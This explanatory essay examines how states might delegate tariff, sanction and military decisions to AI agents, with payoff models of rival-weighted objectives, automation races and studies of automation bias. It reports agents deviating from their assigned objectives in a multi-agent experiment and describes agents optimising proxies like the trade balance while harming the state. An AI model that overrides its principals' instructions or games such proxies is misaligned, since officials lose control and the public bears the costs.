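# Delegating government decisions to AI agents in strategic competition between states

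## What governments delegate to AI agents today, and what they could delegate

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as searching records, sending messages, filing forms or running code, whereas a chatbot only answers. Governments have started to use agents for licences, IT support and work on military networks, and also use language models (AI systems trained on text, on which most current agents are built) to draft diplomatic cables and prepare military plans. Scholars of international security now ask what would happen if rival states let agents choose policy against each other, for example if one state's agent raised a tariff or answered a cyberattack and the other state's agent chose the response.

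The principal is the person or body an agent acts for, such as a trade minister or a general staff. Delegation means giving the agent authority to make or carry out a decision that an official would otherwise handle. The objective is whatever the agent works to achieve. It can come from the training of the underlying model, from written instructions, or from a score that the agent tries to raise, and these sources can give the agent different objectives. For example, a ministry may write "protect our steelmakers" in the instructions while the score depends only on the tonnage of imports.

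Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, find no universally accepted definition of "agentic". They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more complex its environment and goal, the more independently it carries out tasks, and the better it adapts. In their account, people still set the broad goals of today's agents. The U.S. Code defines AI more broadly, as any machine-based system that, for human-defined objectives, makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". This covers both software that briefs a minister and software that replaces one. A government's announcement that it has adopted AI, or even agents, therefore does not show how much authority it has delegated. The amount can range from none to a great deal, however capable the agent is.

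### Four degrees of delegation, and one tariff

Suppose State B raises its duty on State A's steel from 5 to 25 per cent, and State A's trade ministry has to respond. The ministry could involve an agent in four ways.

1. Advice. The agent estimates the damage to State A's steelmakers and drafts several possible responses with their likely costs. The minister picks one, or ignores them all.
2. Approval. The agent settles on one response, say a 20 per cent duty on State B's farm machinery, and prepares the legal order and the change to the customs software. Nothing takes effect until an official signs.
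3. Bounded action. The ministry has laid down limits in advance: duties of up to 25 per cent, on goods worth no more than $2 billion a year, never on medicines, for at most sixty days. Inside those limits the agent chooses the goods and the rate and puts the duty into force. Officials learn of it afterwards and can reverse it.
4. Unreviewed action. The agent has an objective and access to the customs system. It chooses the target, the rate and the duration, and when State B hits back it chooses the next round too. No official checks its choices.

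The degree of delegation can vary by decision, even for the same agent, which might advise on tariffs but act within limits on customs refunds. Even advice has some influence, since a minister who reads four options that all involve taking action will probably act.

The largest step is from having an official approve each action to letting an agent act alone within set limits. Officials who approve each action can consider the specific case and current circumstances, while those who write limits must plan for a whole class of cases before any has happened. The limits protect only against what the drafters foresaw. In the tariff example, the $2 billion cap applies to each response. If State B retaliates three times in a fortnight, State A's agent can put duties on $6 billion of goods without breaking a rule, leading to a trade war that nobody in the ministry chose.

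Human approval can also weaken without any change in the rules. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point to automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. If an official signs four hundred of an agent's orders a week and rejects none, the agent is acting with almost no review, even though each order is formally approved. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious error, but it is not enough to find out whether the sensor data is right. The rejection rate, the minutes spent on each case, and whether the official has any information that the agent did not supply would help show how much a government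 has really delegated.

### The Emirati programme

The United Arab Emirates has set the boldest public target. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the new systems. This gives ministers a reason to label ordinary software an agent, and little reason to hold back an agent they have doubts about.

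The Cabinet followed in May with a governance framework. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes a team in each ministry under the minister, training for 80,000 federal employees, and a first phase that covers services to the public and businesses. The first four agents came out the same week. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National reported that the procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods for the state, the tax agent helps to verify data for audits, and the "customer happiness" agent finds information for human staff who deal with the public. These three agents only give advice or come close to it, while the technical support agent, which is to manage IT services, appears to be the only one that would take action itself.

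Some systems were taking actions themselves by the autumn. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency WAM, describes a trade-licence renewal that the emirate of Ajman completed through an agent in July. The system notifies a business before its licence expires and directs it to an assistant, which arranges a new tenancy contract with the municipality if the business needs one and then renews the licence. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without a request. Dubai's electricity and water authority said that it had converted 16 of its 21 services in under ninety days. The actions in these examples are limited, the rules are clear, and mistakes are usually easy to undo.

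They are also mostly services of individual emirates, whereas the 50 per cent target covers the federal government. WAM noted that other services were still in development. The headline numbers are hard to interpret. WAM reported that TAMM handles 95 per cent of requests "using AI", which includes both requests that an agent completed and requests that a model only sorted. Nearly all the public evidence on the programme comes from Emirati officials and state media, so the number of services that agents actually run is unknown.

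The "Strategic Government Workstream" is a newer part of the programme and the closest to policy. More than a hundred officials met to start it on 9 August 2026, a date given in Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. According to Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*, it has seven areas. Three bear on what the state decides: policies, the planning of strategy and projects, and "foresight and strategic intelligence". The other four concern government organisation, performance, innovation and national competitiveness. Officials at the meeting discussed the principle that "humans lead and Agentic AI enables", which fits poorly with April's talk of autonomous decision-making. Zawya, a business news site, reported that two offices at the centre of the state, the Ministry of Cabinet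 Affairs and the Presidential Court, each aim for 75 per cent, a higher target than the rest of the government has, and that the ministry wants to spend less time on strategies, policies and legislation.

In late November the Cabinet approved a full strategy. It includes FedAI, a shared platform for building agents, and a target of cutting the time needed to develop strategies by at least half, as reported in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Mira, an assistant through which the public will reach government services, is due in March 2027. By November, the wording of the main target had softened to operating models "supported by" agentic AI. The change may only be due to translation, but a ministry could meet the November version with drafting tools alone.

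None of this amounts to an agent making foreign policy. The workstream's seven areas do not include trade, defence or diplomacy by name, though "foresight and strategic intelligence" could come to involve all three. At the meeting where it adopted the April target, the Cabinet also renewed the committee that oversees free-trade negotiations. The committee's members are ministers, the central bank governor and the head of customs.

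### Foreign-policy and military uses

The best-documented case in diplomacy is StateChat, the US State Department's chatbot, which helps staff with research and with drafting cables, the formal reports that embassies send home. TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the federal fund that paid for the chatbot, reports that it reaches 62,000 employees and that users say it saves them an average of two hours a week. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups StateChat with two Defense Department chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. It describes the models in these tools as capable assistants for summarising data and generating text, but its tests found biases in how such models handle critical foreign-policy decisions.

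The State Department was still "at an exploration stage" with agents in April 2026. Its acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, named the relocation of diplomats as a leading candidate for their use. Diplomats move every two or three years, with families, schools and pets to consider, and the process runs through dozens of separate computer systems. According to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026), she ruled out agents for foreign-policy decisions but allowed that they might stress-test policies. The department's published strategy goes somewhat further. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed crisis response and the oversight of foreign assistance among the planned uses. "Crisis response" could mean booking evacuation flights or ranking the options for a president, and so far it is only an aim. Agents that do the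 work of diplomats exist mainly as experiments. *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes building simulated embassies and recommends that governments begin with low-stakes pilots.

Armed forces have gone further. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, which already offered Google's Gemini, added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026. Pentagon teams build small agents for particular tasks. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an officer says that an agent built by their team cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

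Planning is closer to strategy. The Thunderforge programme supplies planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and for Europe, and *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster in independent tests. The claim deserves some caution because it comes with promotion for an e-book by Scale AI, which sells such systems, and the testing organisation is not named. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool closer to combat, which proposes targets for commanders to consider. ARI cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, which is far less delegation than letting a model decide whether to launch a raid.

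US Army Cyber Command shows the clearest movement along the scale. Since April 2026 it has built agents for roles such as data engineer and exploitation analyst (someone who studies how to get into a target's systems), and it uses them to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human remains in the loop for all of this work, and that his staff review, daily and weekly, which tasks the agents could do alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports both statements and describes plans for Project Griffin, whose agents are meant to detect intrusions on Army networks and respond to them autonomously. The command therefore operates at the approval level today, with a declared path to bounded action. The Army's principal cyber adviser defended the pace by citing what adversaries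 might do with the same technology. A larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is only planned. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported deadlines for the command, which the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state lets an AI agent decide foreign policy matters such as tariffs, sanctions, negotiating positions or the use of force. This lack of evidence is much more informative about tariffs and treaties than about cyber operations and intelligence work, which governments routinely conceal. Tariffs and treaties require published texts and a responsible signatory, so it would be hard to hide that an agent was deciding them, although an official could easily conceal signing whatever the agent drafted.

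### Advising on force, deciding on force, and the law

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war. In the first, a decision-support system predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a response, and people make the final decision. Early versions exist. Erskine and Miller cite reports of tests in which a security consultancy and contractors to US special forces tried to predict attacks. In the second, an automated self-defence system works out a response and carries it out. Such a system could start an armed conflict even if nobody designed it to declare war. For example, two states' underwater drones might meet, and one might misread the other's manoeuvre and fire. An automated reply to a cyberattack could also start a conflict.

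Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable". The military contracts that AI companies have signed since 2024 are some evidence that it is imminent. The claim that it is inevitable is a forecast, and a government can still decline to automate a particular response.

Whether a leader may lawfully delegate a decision to use force is a separate question from whether a machine would make it well. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) argued that algorithms could make decisions on force more accurate but could also harm the states that use them, and recommended precautions before states develop such tools. *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (Deeks, 2024) argues that states may come to think they need autonomous responses to hypersonic missiles, and that a system with that authority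 may in effect hold the power to start a war. It leaves the legality of such delegation to each state's domestic law and urges governments to resolve the question before they introduce such autonomy.

In the United States the problem has two layers. The Constitution vests legislative power in Congress, and the nondelegation principle, as the National Constitution Center explains it, requires Congress to make the law itself and not pass that power to the executive or the courts. Congress has nonetheless passed a good deal to presidents. Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, takes up a point that two Supreme Court justices raised at the hearing on President Trump's tariffs: Congress can give a power away by a bare majority but probably needs a supermajority to get it back, because a president can veto the bill that would reclaim it. An agent with tariff authority would therefore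 exercise a power that Congress already finds hard to recover. (A president could still take it back from the agent with one order.)

The next layer of delegation is from the president to the AI agent. An old rule of agency law, which the Federalist Society recalls in a discussion of nondelegation, holds that a person chosen to exercise a power because of their personal qualities may not delegate it. Voters choose a president partly for judgement in a crisis, so the rule seems to forbid delegating that judgement to software. The reply is that bounded action delegates no judgement, because the president made the decision when he set the limits and the agent only applies them, much as a customs computer applies a rate. This reply is sound for a fixed rate but weak when the agent must first judge whether an attack has happened or who carried it out, because the rule was meant to leave that judgement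 to a person.

Even lawful delegation would remove checks that are not written into law. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* observes that human subordinates sometimes refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, while an AI agent may be perfectly obedient to its principal. It acknowledges that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, and it leaves open when requiring human approval actually makes anyone accountable.

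### Escalation, the escalation ladder and the security dilemma

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including an economic one. State A would raise the intensity if it answered the steel duty with a higher duty on farm machinery, and would widen the scope if it froze State B's bank assets, because the dispute would then spread from trade to finance.

An escalation ladder ranks possible moves from concession at the bottom to all-out war at the top. The moves on a short ladder might be to withdraw a tariff, protest, retaliate in kind, impose sanctions, disable a port's computers, blockade the port, bomb it, and invade. Researchers who run simulated crises use such ladders to give each move a numerical score, so that they can compare players who face the same events. The order, and therefore the scoring, is partly a matter of opinion. For example, people may disagree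 about whether a cyberattack on a port is worse than sanctions that empty its warehouses.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Suppose State A, purely to defend itself, lets an agent shut down intruders on its military networks without asking anyone. State B knows that such an agent can probably also break into networks, and it cannot see whether State A uses the agent only for defence. So State B gives its own agent wider authority, and State A then has the same doubt about State B's agent. Neither state wanted a conflict, but each now faces a rival whose software can attack without human approval.

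## What happens when an agent is scored against a rival state

A minister can tell officials to act in the national interest and let them work out what that means for steel policy. An agent with authority to act needs a more definite instruction because it has to rank its options, and any ranking implies a view of what the state values and how much of one good it would give up for another. If that view also counts harm to the rival as a benefit, two such agents can do considerable damage to their own states.

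### Turning the national interest into a score

Suppose retaliating against State B's steel duty would save 2,000 jobs in State A's steelworks and cost its farmers $400 million in lost exports. To choose between retaliating and doing nothing, the agent needs an exchange rate between jobs and farm exports. At $300,000 a job, the saved jobs count for $600 million and the agent retaliates. At $100,000 a job, they count for $200 million and it does nothing. The agent's score fixes this rate before anyone has seen the case. Cabinets rarely write down such a rate. The ministers for industry and agriculture argue, the prime minister settles the matter for this case, and next year's case may go the other way. This lets ministers with different priorities agree on an action and change their minds later.

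Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why the rate is hard to choose. Governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival at the same time. Foreign policy doesn't come from a single principal with fixed preferences, because ministries compete and domestic politics limits what a government can ratify. Success is hard to recognise even afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened if State A had kept quiet, and State B has reasons to misrepresent how much the retaliation hurt. Pozniak and Sania conclude that defining success is partly a political act.

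Researchers have barely tested AI on this kind of work. Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 papers and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven of those used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins. Governments may also run classified tests. Tests of negotiating agents usually reward one or two quantities, such as price, and rarely measure whether an agreement lasts. An agent trained on such a test could learn to negotiate the best price in a treaty that the other side then abandons.

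### Who sets the objective

The leader may set a broad aim, such as keeping State B from getting ahead in steel. The ministry then turns that aim into figures it already collects, which differ between a trade ministry and a treasury. The supplier usually chooses the agent's training score before the ministry buys the agent, and can update the model later. Pozniak and Sania point out that suppliers have commercial reasons to say little about failures, and that ministries and allies that buy from the same supplier may all have the same fault.

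The training of the underlying model also shapes how an agent treats a rival, even if the developer never considered foreign policy. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Rates also changed sharply between versions, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive releases of OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's Flash series. Abstract games played for points are poor evidence of how a model would handle a tariff,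 but these changes suggest that a ministry could alter its agent's conduct towards a rival just by installing an update.

Written instructions do not reliably override these tendencies. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each agent had an explicit private objective and chose between a local action and a query that helped the whole group. When an agent's share of the group benefit was small enough, the local action better served its private objective. Of two Anthropic models, Fable still chose the query in 97.9 per cent of these cases and Opus in 46.3 per cent, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. These departures were generous, but a trade minister might object as much to an agent that made concessions against instructions as to one that started a dispute.

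### The rival weight

Some objectives explicitly count a rival's losses as gains. The rival weight, λ, is the share of a rival's loss that the objective counts as a gain for the agent's own state. At λ = 0, the agent values only its own state's payoff. At λ = 0.5, it counts a dollar lost by the rival as fifty cents gained. At λ = 1, it values only the difference between the two states' payoffs, and at λ = −1, it values both payoffs equally.

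A small model shows what the weight does. Two states each choose an effort x, which could stand for export subsidies, naval patrols or intrusions into the other's networks. State i's payoff, with j as its rival, is

πᵢ = a(xᵢ − xⱼ) − (c/2)xᵢ²

The first term is what the state wins by outdoing its rival, with a as the value of each unit of lead. One state's win here is exactly the other's loss. The second term is the cost of effort, which climbs faster the more effort the state makes. State i's agent maximises πᵢ − λπⱼ. One more unit of effort brings its own state a, and also takes a from the rival, which the agent counts as a further λa. The extra unit costs cxᵢ. The agent stops where gain and cost are equal, at

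x = a(1 + λ)/c

The rival's effort does not appear in this expression, so each agent chooses the same level whatever the other does. If both agents have the same λ, their efforts cancel out, nobody gains a lead, and each state is left with only the cost:

π = −a²(1 + λ)²/(2c)

With a = c = 1, the results are as follows.

| State A's λ | State B's λ | Effort of A and B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
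| 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | −1.125 | −1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 and 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

At λ = −1 both agents choose zero effort and neither state loses anything. At λ = 0, which is ordinary self-interest, each state loses 0.5 competing for a lead that neither gets, and at λ = 1 the loss is four times as large. Removing the rival weight would therefore not end wasteful competition. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, reaches a related conclusion with a richer model, in which states that arm to deter each other make peace less valuable to themselves and so have to arm further.

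In the fifth row, only State A's agent has a rival weight. State A finishes 0.5 ahead of State B but 0.5 worse off than it would have been with a self-interested agent. An official who looked only at the gap between the two states would call this a success.

With a = c = 1, a state's payoff for any pair of weights works out as −½ − λᵢ²/2 − λⱼ. A small weight therefore costs the state that adopts it almost nothing. At λ = 0.1 the state loses 0.005 and its rival loses 0.1, twenty times as much. A government has little reason to notice a slight hostility in its own agent, while the rival has good reason to worry about it. Goodwill on one side only is expensive too. In the last row State A's agent values both states equally, State B's does not, and State A pays as much as it would for one-sided rivalry. (A government might also choose an objective for its effect on a rival's behaviour, but these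 agents do not react to each other, so that motive has no force here.)

The weight λ matters most when both sides could lose heavily. Suppose a move leads to a disaster, perhaps a banking collapse or a war, in which each state loses 100. The agent scores it as −100 + 100λ, which is −100 at λ = 0, −50 at λ = 0.5, and zero at λ = 1. An agent with λ = 1 is therefore indifferent to whether the disaster happens, and if the rival would lose 101, it scores the disaster as a gain. It also gives a score of zero to a treaty worth 100 to each side. No government would knowingly choose this, but instructing an agent to "maximise our lead over State B" sets λ = 1.

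### What the model leaves out

The model has only one round, but real agents would respond to each other. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied repeated games in which agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a shared resource or chose how much to produce. They described each agent's behaviour with a formula that includes a weight θ on the other players' payoffs (θ = −λ, where λ is the rival weight) and a penalty for departing from the others' actions. Agents told to maximise the current round's profit settled on the behaviour that self-interest predicts. When told that mutual restraint would be profitable and how to signal it, evenly matched agents drifted towards θ = 1 (λ = −1). θ fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent broke the pattern, and it shrank as the last round approached.

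The prompt in those games spelled out a cooperative strategy, which explains much of the result. The formula also keeps θ at or above zero, so it cannot describe an agent that tries to harm its opponent. Still, the results make it doubtful that an agent's rival weight is a constant that an inspector could measure once and rely on.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. The agents that Yao and colleagues studied did not know each other's payoffs, so they assumed that their opponent's were like their own. A large state's agent that did the same might judge a sanction mild because its own economy could absorb it, and badly underestimate the harm to a small state.

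Finally, the model leaves out trade. The two payoffs can never add up to more than zero, but real economies gain from trade and lose those gains in a conflict. For states that trade heavily with each other, the figures in the table probably understate the losses that a rival weight causes.

### When a rival's gain is a real loss

Scholars of international relations were debating how much weight states put on a rival's gains decades before anyone proposed building that weight into software. Liberal institutionalists assumed that states care about absolute gains, meaning how much they get themselves. Realists replied that states must also care about relative gains, because no authority above them can stop a stronger neighbour from attacking. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?"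 A state that takes two-thirds of the benefit of a deal may use the extra gain to damage its partner.

Grieco expressed the idea as a state's own gain minus a coefficient k times the gap in its partner's favour. This ranks outcomes the same way as a rival weight λ of k/(1 + k), so k = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and no finite k reaches λ = 1. Under Grieco's formula, a disaster in which both sides lose 100 still scores −100, even though it leaves no gap. An agent whose only aim is to stay ahead is therefore more rivalrous than the state in Grieco's realist theory.

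Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that Grieco's formula does not match his own prose. Grieco had written that a state will refuse or limit cooperation if its partner gains more. But if the state gains 25, the partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts because the result is positive. An agent instructed to refuse any deal that favours State B, but scored on Grieco's formula, would be told to reject this deal and rewarded for accepting it. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state will join an alliance that benefits its partner more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy, but an agent whose score omits the consequences of refusing would turn that alliance down.

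Grieco distinguished fear of falling behind, which he attributed to all states, from a wish to widen one's own lead, which he attributed to some. In the effort model with a = c = 1, an agent that values its own state's payoff and subtracts only the amount by which the rival is ahead will match any rival effort between 1 and 1.5. Two such agents can stay at 1 indefinitely, though either can draw the other upwards. Two agents with λ = 0.5 go to 1.5 at once, even though the two objectives penalise falling behind equally. The defensive objective is therefore the better choice for a government worried about security.

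*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) models states' concern for relative gains as a result of the constraints they face rather than of what they want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a teacher of international relations, concludes from Powell's work that the degree of concern is an outcome to explain, and that it depends on conditions such as the security dilemma. This fits a case in Grieco's notes, in which Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then dropped its opposition as it grew less worried about getting a fair share of the gains alongside Sweden. An agent with λ fixed at its 1955 value would still have opposed the plan in 1969.

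Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose that a deal gives States A and B 10 each and State C nothing. At λ = 1, an agent that compares State A only with State B scores the deal at 0, while one that compares State A with the average of its two rivals scores it at 5. An objective that names only one rival therefore recreates the two-state case even when there are many states. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco said that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on those assumptions.

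Powell's account seems the most useful for writing an objective. A rival's gain is a real loss when the rival could plausibly turn it into military or coercive power and might use it, as with advanced weapons or control of a strait. Cheaper tractors seem unlikely to pose the same danger. A government that fears what State B will do with its gains can have the agent estimate the future harm and count it as a loss to State A. This is harder than setting λ, and the estimate may be wrong, but the penalty on State B's gains can then shrink as the danger does, and the agent still gives mutual ruin its full weight.

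### Trade balances, territory and other proxies

No ministry can observe a payoff directly, so an agent's score would rest on a proxy, a figure that usually moves with what the government wants. The trade balance (exports minus imports) is convenient because statistical offices publish it regularly, but a recession can improve it, since households with less money buy fewer imports. A duty on machine parts that State A's own factories need can also improve it, at least until those factories lose export orders. An agent could therefore raise the trade balance for some time while making the country poorer. Territory held has the same weakness, because a worthless ridge counts as much as a port of the same area.

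Both figures also introduce rivalry that nobody requested. A larger trade surplus for State A with State B means a larger deficit for State B, and two opposing armies cannot both hold the same land. The blog post on relative gains defends this view of disputes, on the grounds that when two states divide a border region or settle how open a market will be, a better deal for one is worse for the other. That is true of the division itself, but it leaves out the losses from fighting over it, as well as the later benefits of a settlement, which the post treats separately as a dividend.

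An agent scored on the division alone would be worse than one with λ = 1. In the effort model, such a score keeps a(xᵢ − xⱼ) but drops the cost term, so every extra unit of effort raises the score. The λ = 1 agent stops at an effort of 2, while an agent scored on the division alone continues until it reaches a legal or physical limit. Short of those limits, only the caps that officials write for bounded action would restrain it.

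Using more measures helps, but each one needs a weight, which brings back the problem of weighing jobs against farm exports. Pozniak and Sania recommend rewarding systems for showing trade-offs and preserving uncertainty instead of forcing a single answer. An agent that only advises can do this by describing how retaliation would affect steelworkers, farmers, prices and State B, then leaving the choice to the minister. But if the agent imposes the duty itself, it has to settle the trade-off using weights that someone chose before the dispute began.

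## How speed draws decisions to machines and shortens the time to correct them

A trade ministry can understand all these problems with scores and still hand its tariff decisions to an agent, because it expects State B to do the same and does not want to be slower. Once both states have delegated, their agents can answer each other within minutes. Officials may then have one night to notice that a dispute is escalating, when they would once have had months.

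### A game in which both states automate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can each develop AI at a normal pace or rush. The model concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, so it applies to AI agents in ministries only by analogy, but its structure needs little change.

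Each of two states can either wait, which keeps officials in charge of every decision, or automate. One state gains the advantage in their dispute and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of gaining the advantage. If only one automates, the state that waited has a chance x, which is below one half. If either automates, both also lose c, because an agent's mistake could start a conflict that hurts them both.

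With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with State A's first.

| | State B waits | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| State A waits | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| State A automates | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

If State B waits, State A gets 7.4 by automating and 6 by waiting. If State B automates, State A gets 5 by automating and 2.6 by waiting. State A therefore automates whatever it expects State B to do. State B reasons the same way, so each gets 5, when each would have gotten 6 if both had waited.

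This happens whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is a state's expected gain from automating while its rival waits, here 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The result would not hold if the cost c were above 2.4. It would also fail if the upper hand were worth less (at B = 7 the left side falls to 0.9) or if speed mattered less to who wins the dispute (at x = 0.4 it falls to 0.8).

Undoing it does not make the states safe. At c = 3, each state gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both automate. Waiting is then the best reply to waiting, but automating is still the best reply to automating, so State A does better to automate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that State B has automated. A rival weight makes matters worse. Automating against a waiting rival lowers State A's payoff by only 0.6 and State B's by 5.4. If State A counts State B's losses as gains, with weight λ = 0.12, it again does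 better to automate whatever State B does.

In the model, the full cost arrives as soon as one state automates, so the second state to automate adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications, and it looks doubtful for agents in ministries, since two agents that can each misread an event should go wrong more often than one. If each state's automation adds its own cost c, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does when c is above 2.4. A government deciding whether to follow its rival should therefore ask how much danger its own agent would add, which people tend to stop asking once they start talking about a race.

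States also choose more than once. In the repeated version of the game, caution can last if it brings enough benefit in the meantime and each side can punish a rival that rushes. That game ends when someone develops the technology, which strengthens the temptation to rush. Putting agents in a customs office does not end the competition, and a government can switch them off, so repetition ought to do more to sustain caution here, but only if each state can see what the other has automated.

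### Deference to machine advice

The automation bias described earlier can also lead a ministry to drift into delegation without deciding to. Researchers have measured how readily people accept a machine's advice.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to the rest. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people working alone got 45.8 per cent right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Average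 confidence was 65.3 out of 100 among people working alone and 77.0 among those with the chatbot, although about half of its answers were wrong.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 per cent). But time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on a puzzle that everyone had to solve alone. Hurried people who regularly used the chatbot still got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct. So the faster the exchange, the more useful a good machine is compared with an unaided official, which is a legitimate reason to delegate even if people are no more inclined to defer to machines.

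In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. A foreign ministry would struggle to reproduce this large improvement, because officials cannot find out immediately after imposing a sanction whether it was the right choice.

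The experiments used puzzles with definite answers, and the participants were not officials. A ministry would also soon stop using an agent that was wrong half the time. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) points out that deferring to a machine may be rational when the machine is more accurate. The experiments are stronger evidence that people are bad at telling good advice from bad than that they should take less advice from machines.

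AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers made the AI almost always wrong, so the size of the effect with a good system is unknown. The effect would matter most in intelligence work. On the first day after a cyberattack, "we don't know yet" may be the only honest answer an analyst can give about which state was responsible, and an agent that names one makes that answer harder to give.

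Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the experiment closest to a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, most participants received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for people with some familiarity, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. But these estimates suggest that a short briefing on AI could make a minister more deferential than no briefing would.

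Office procedure can add to the effect. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. In many approval systems, an official can approve an order with one click but has to write a justification to reject it. Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when two accidents involving the US Patriot air-defence system killed three people. The causes included faults in the automatic identification of aircraft and missiles and an established practice of leaving the system in its automated settings.

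### The case for speed, and what holds governments back

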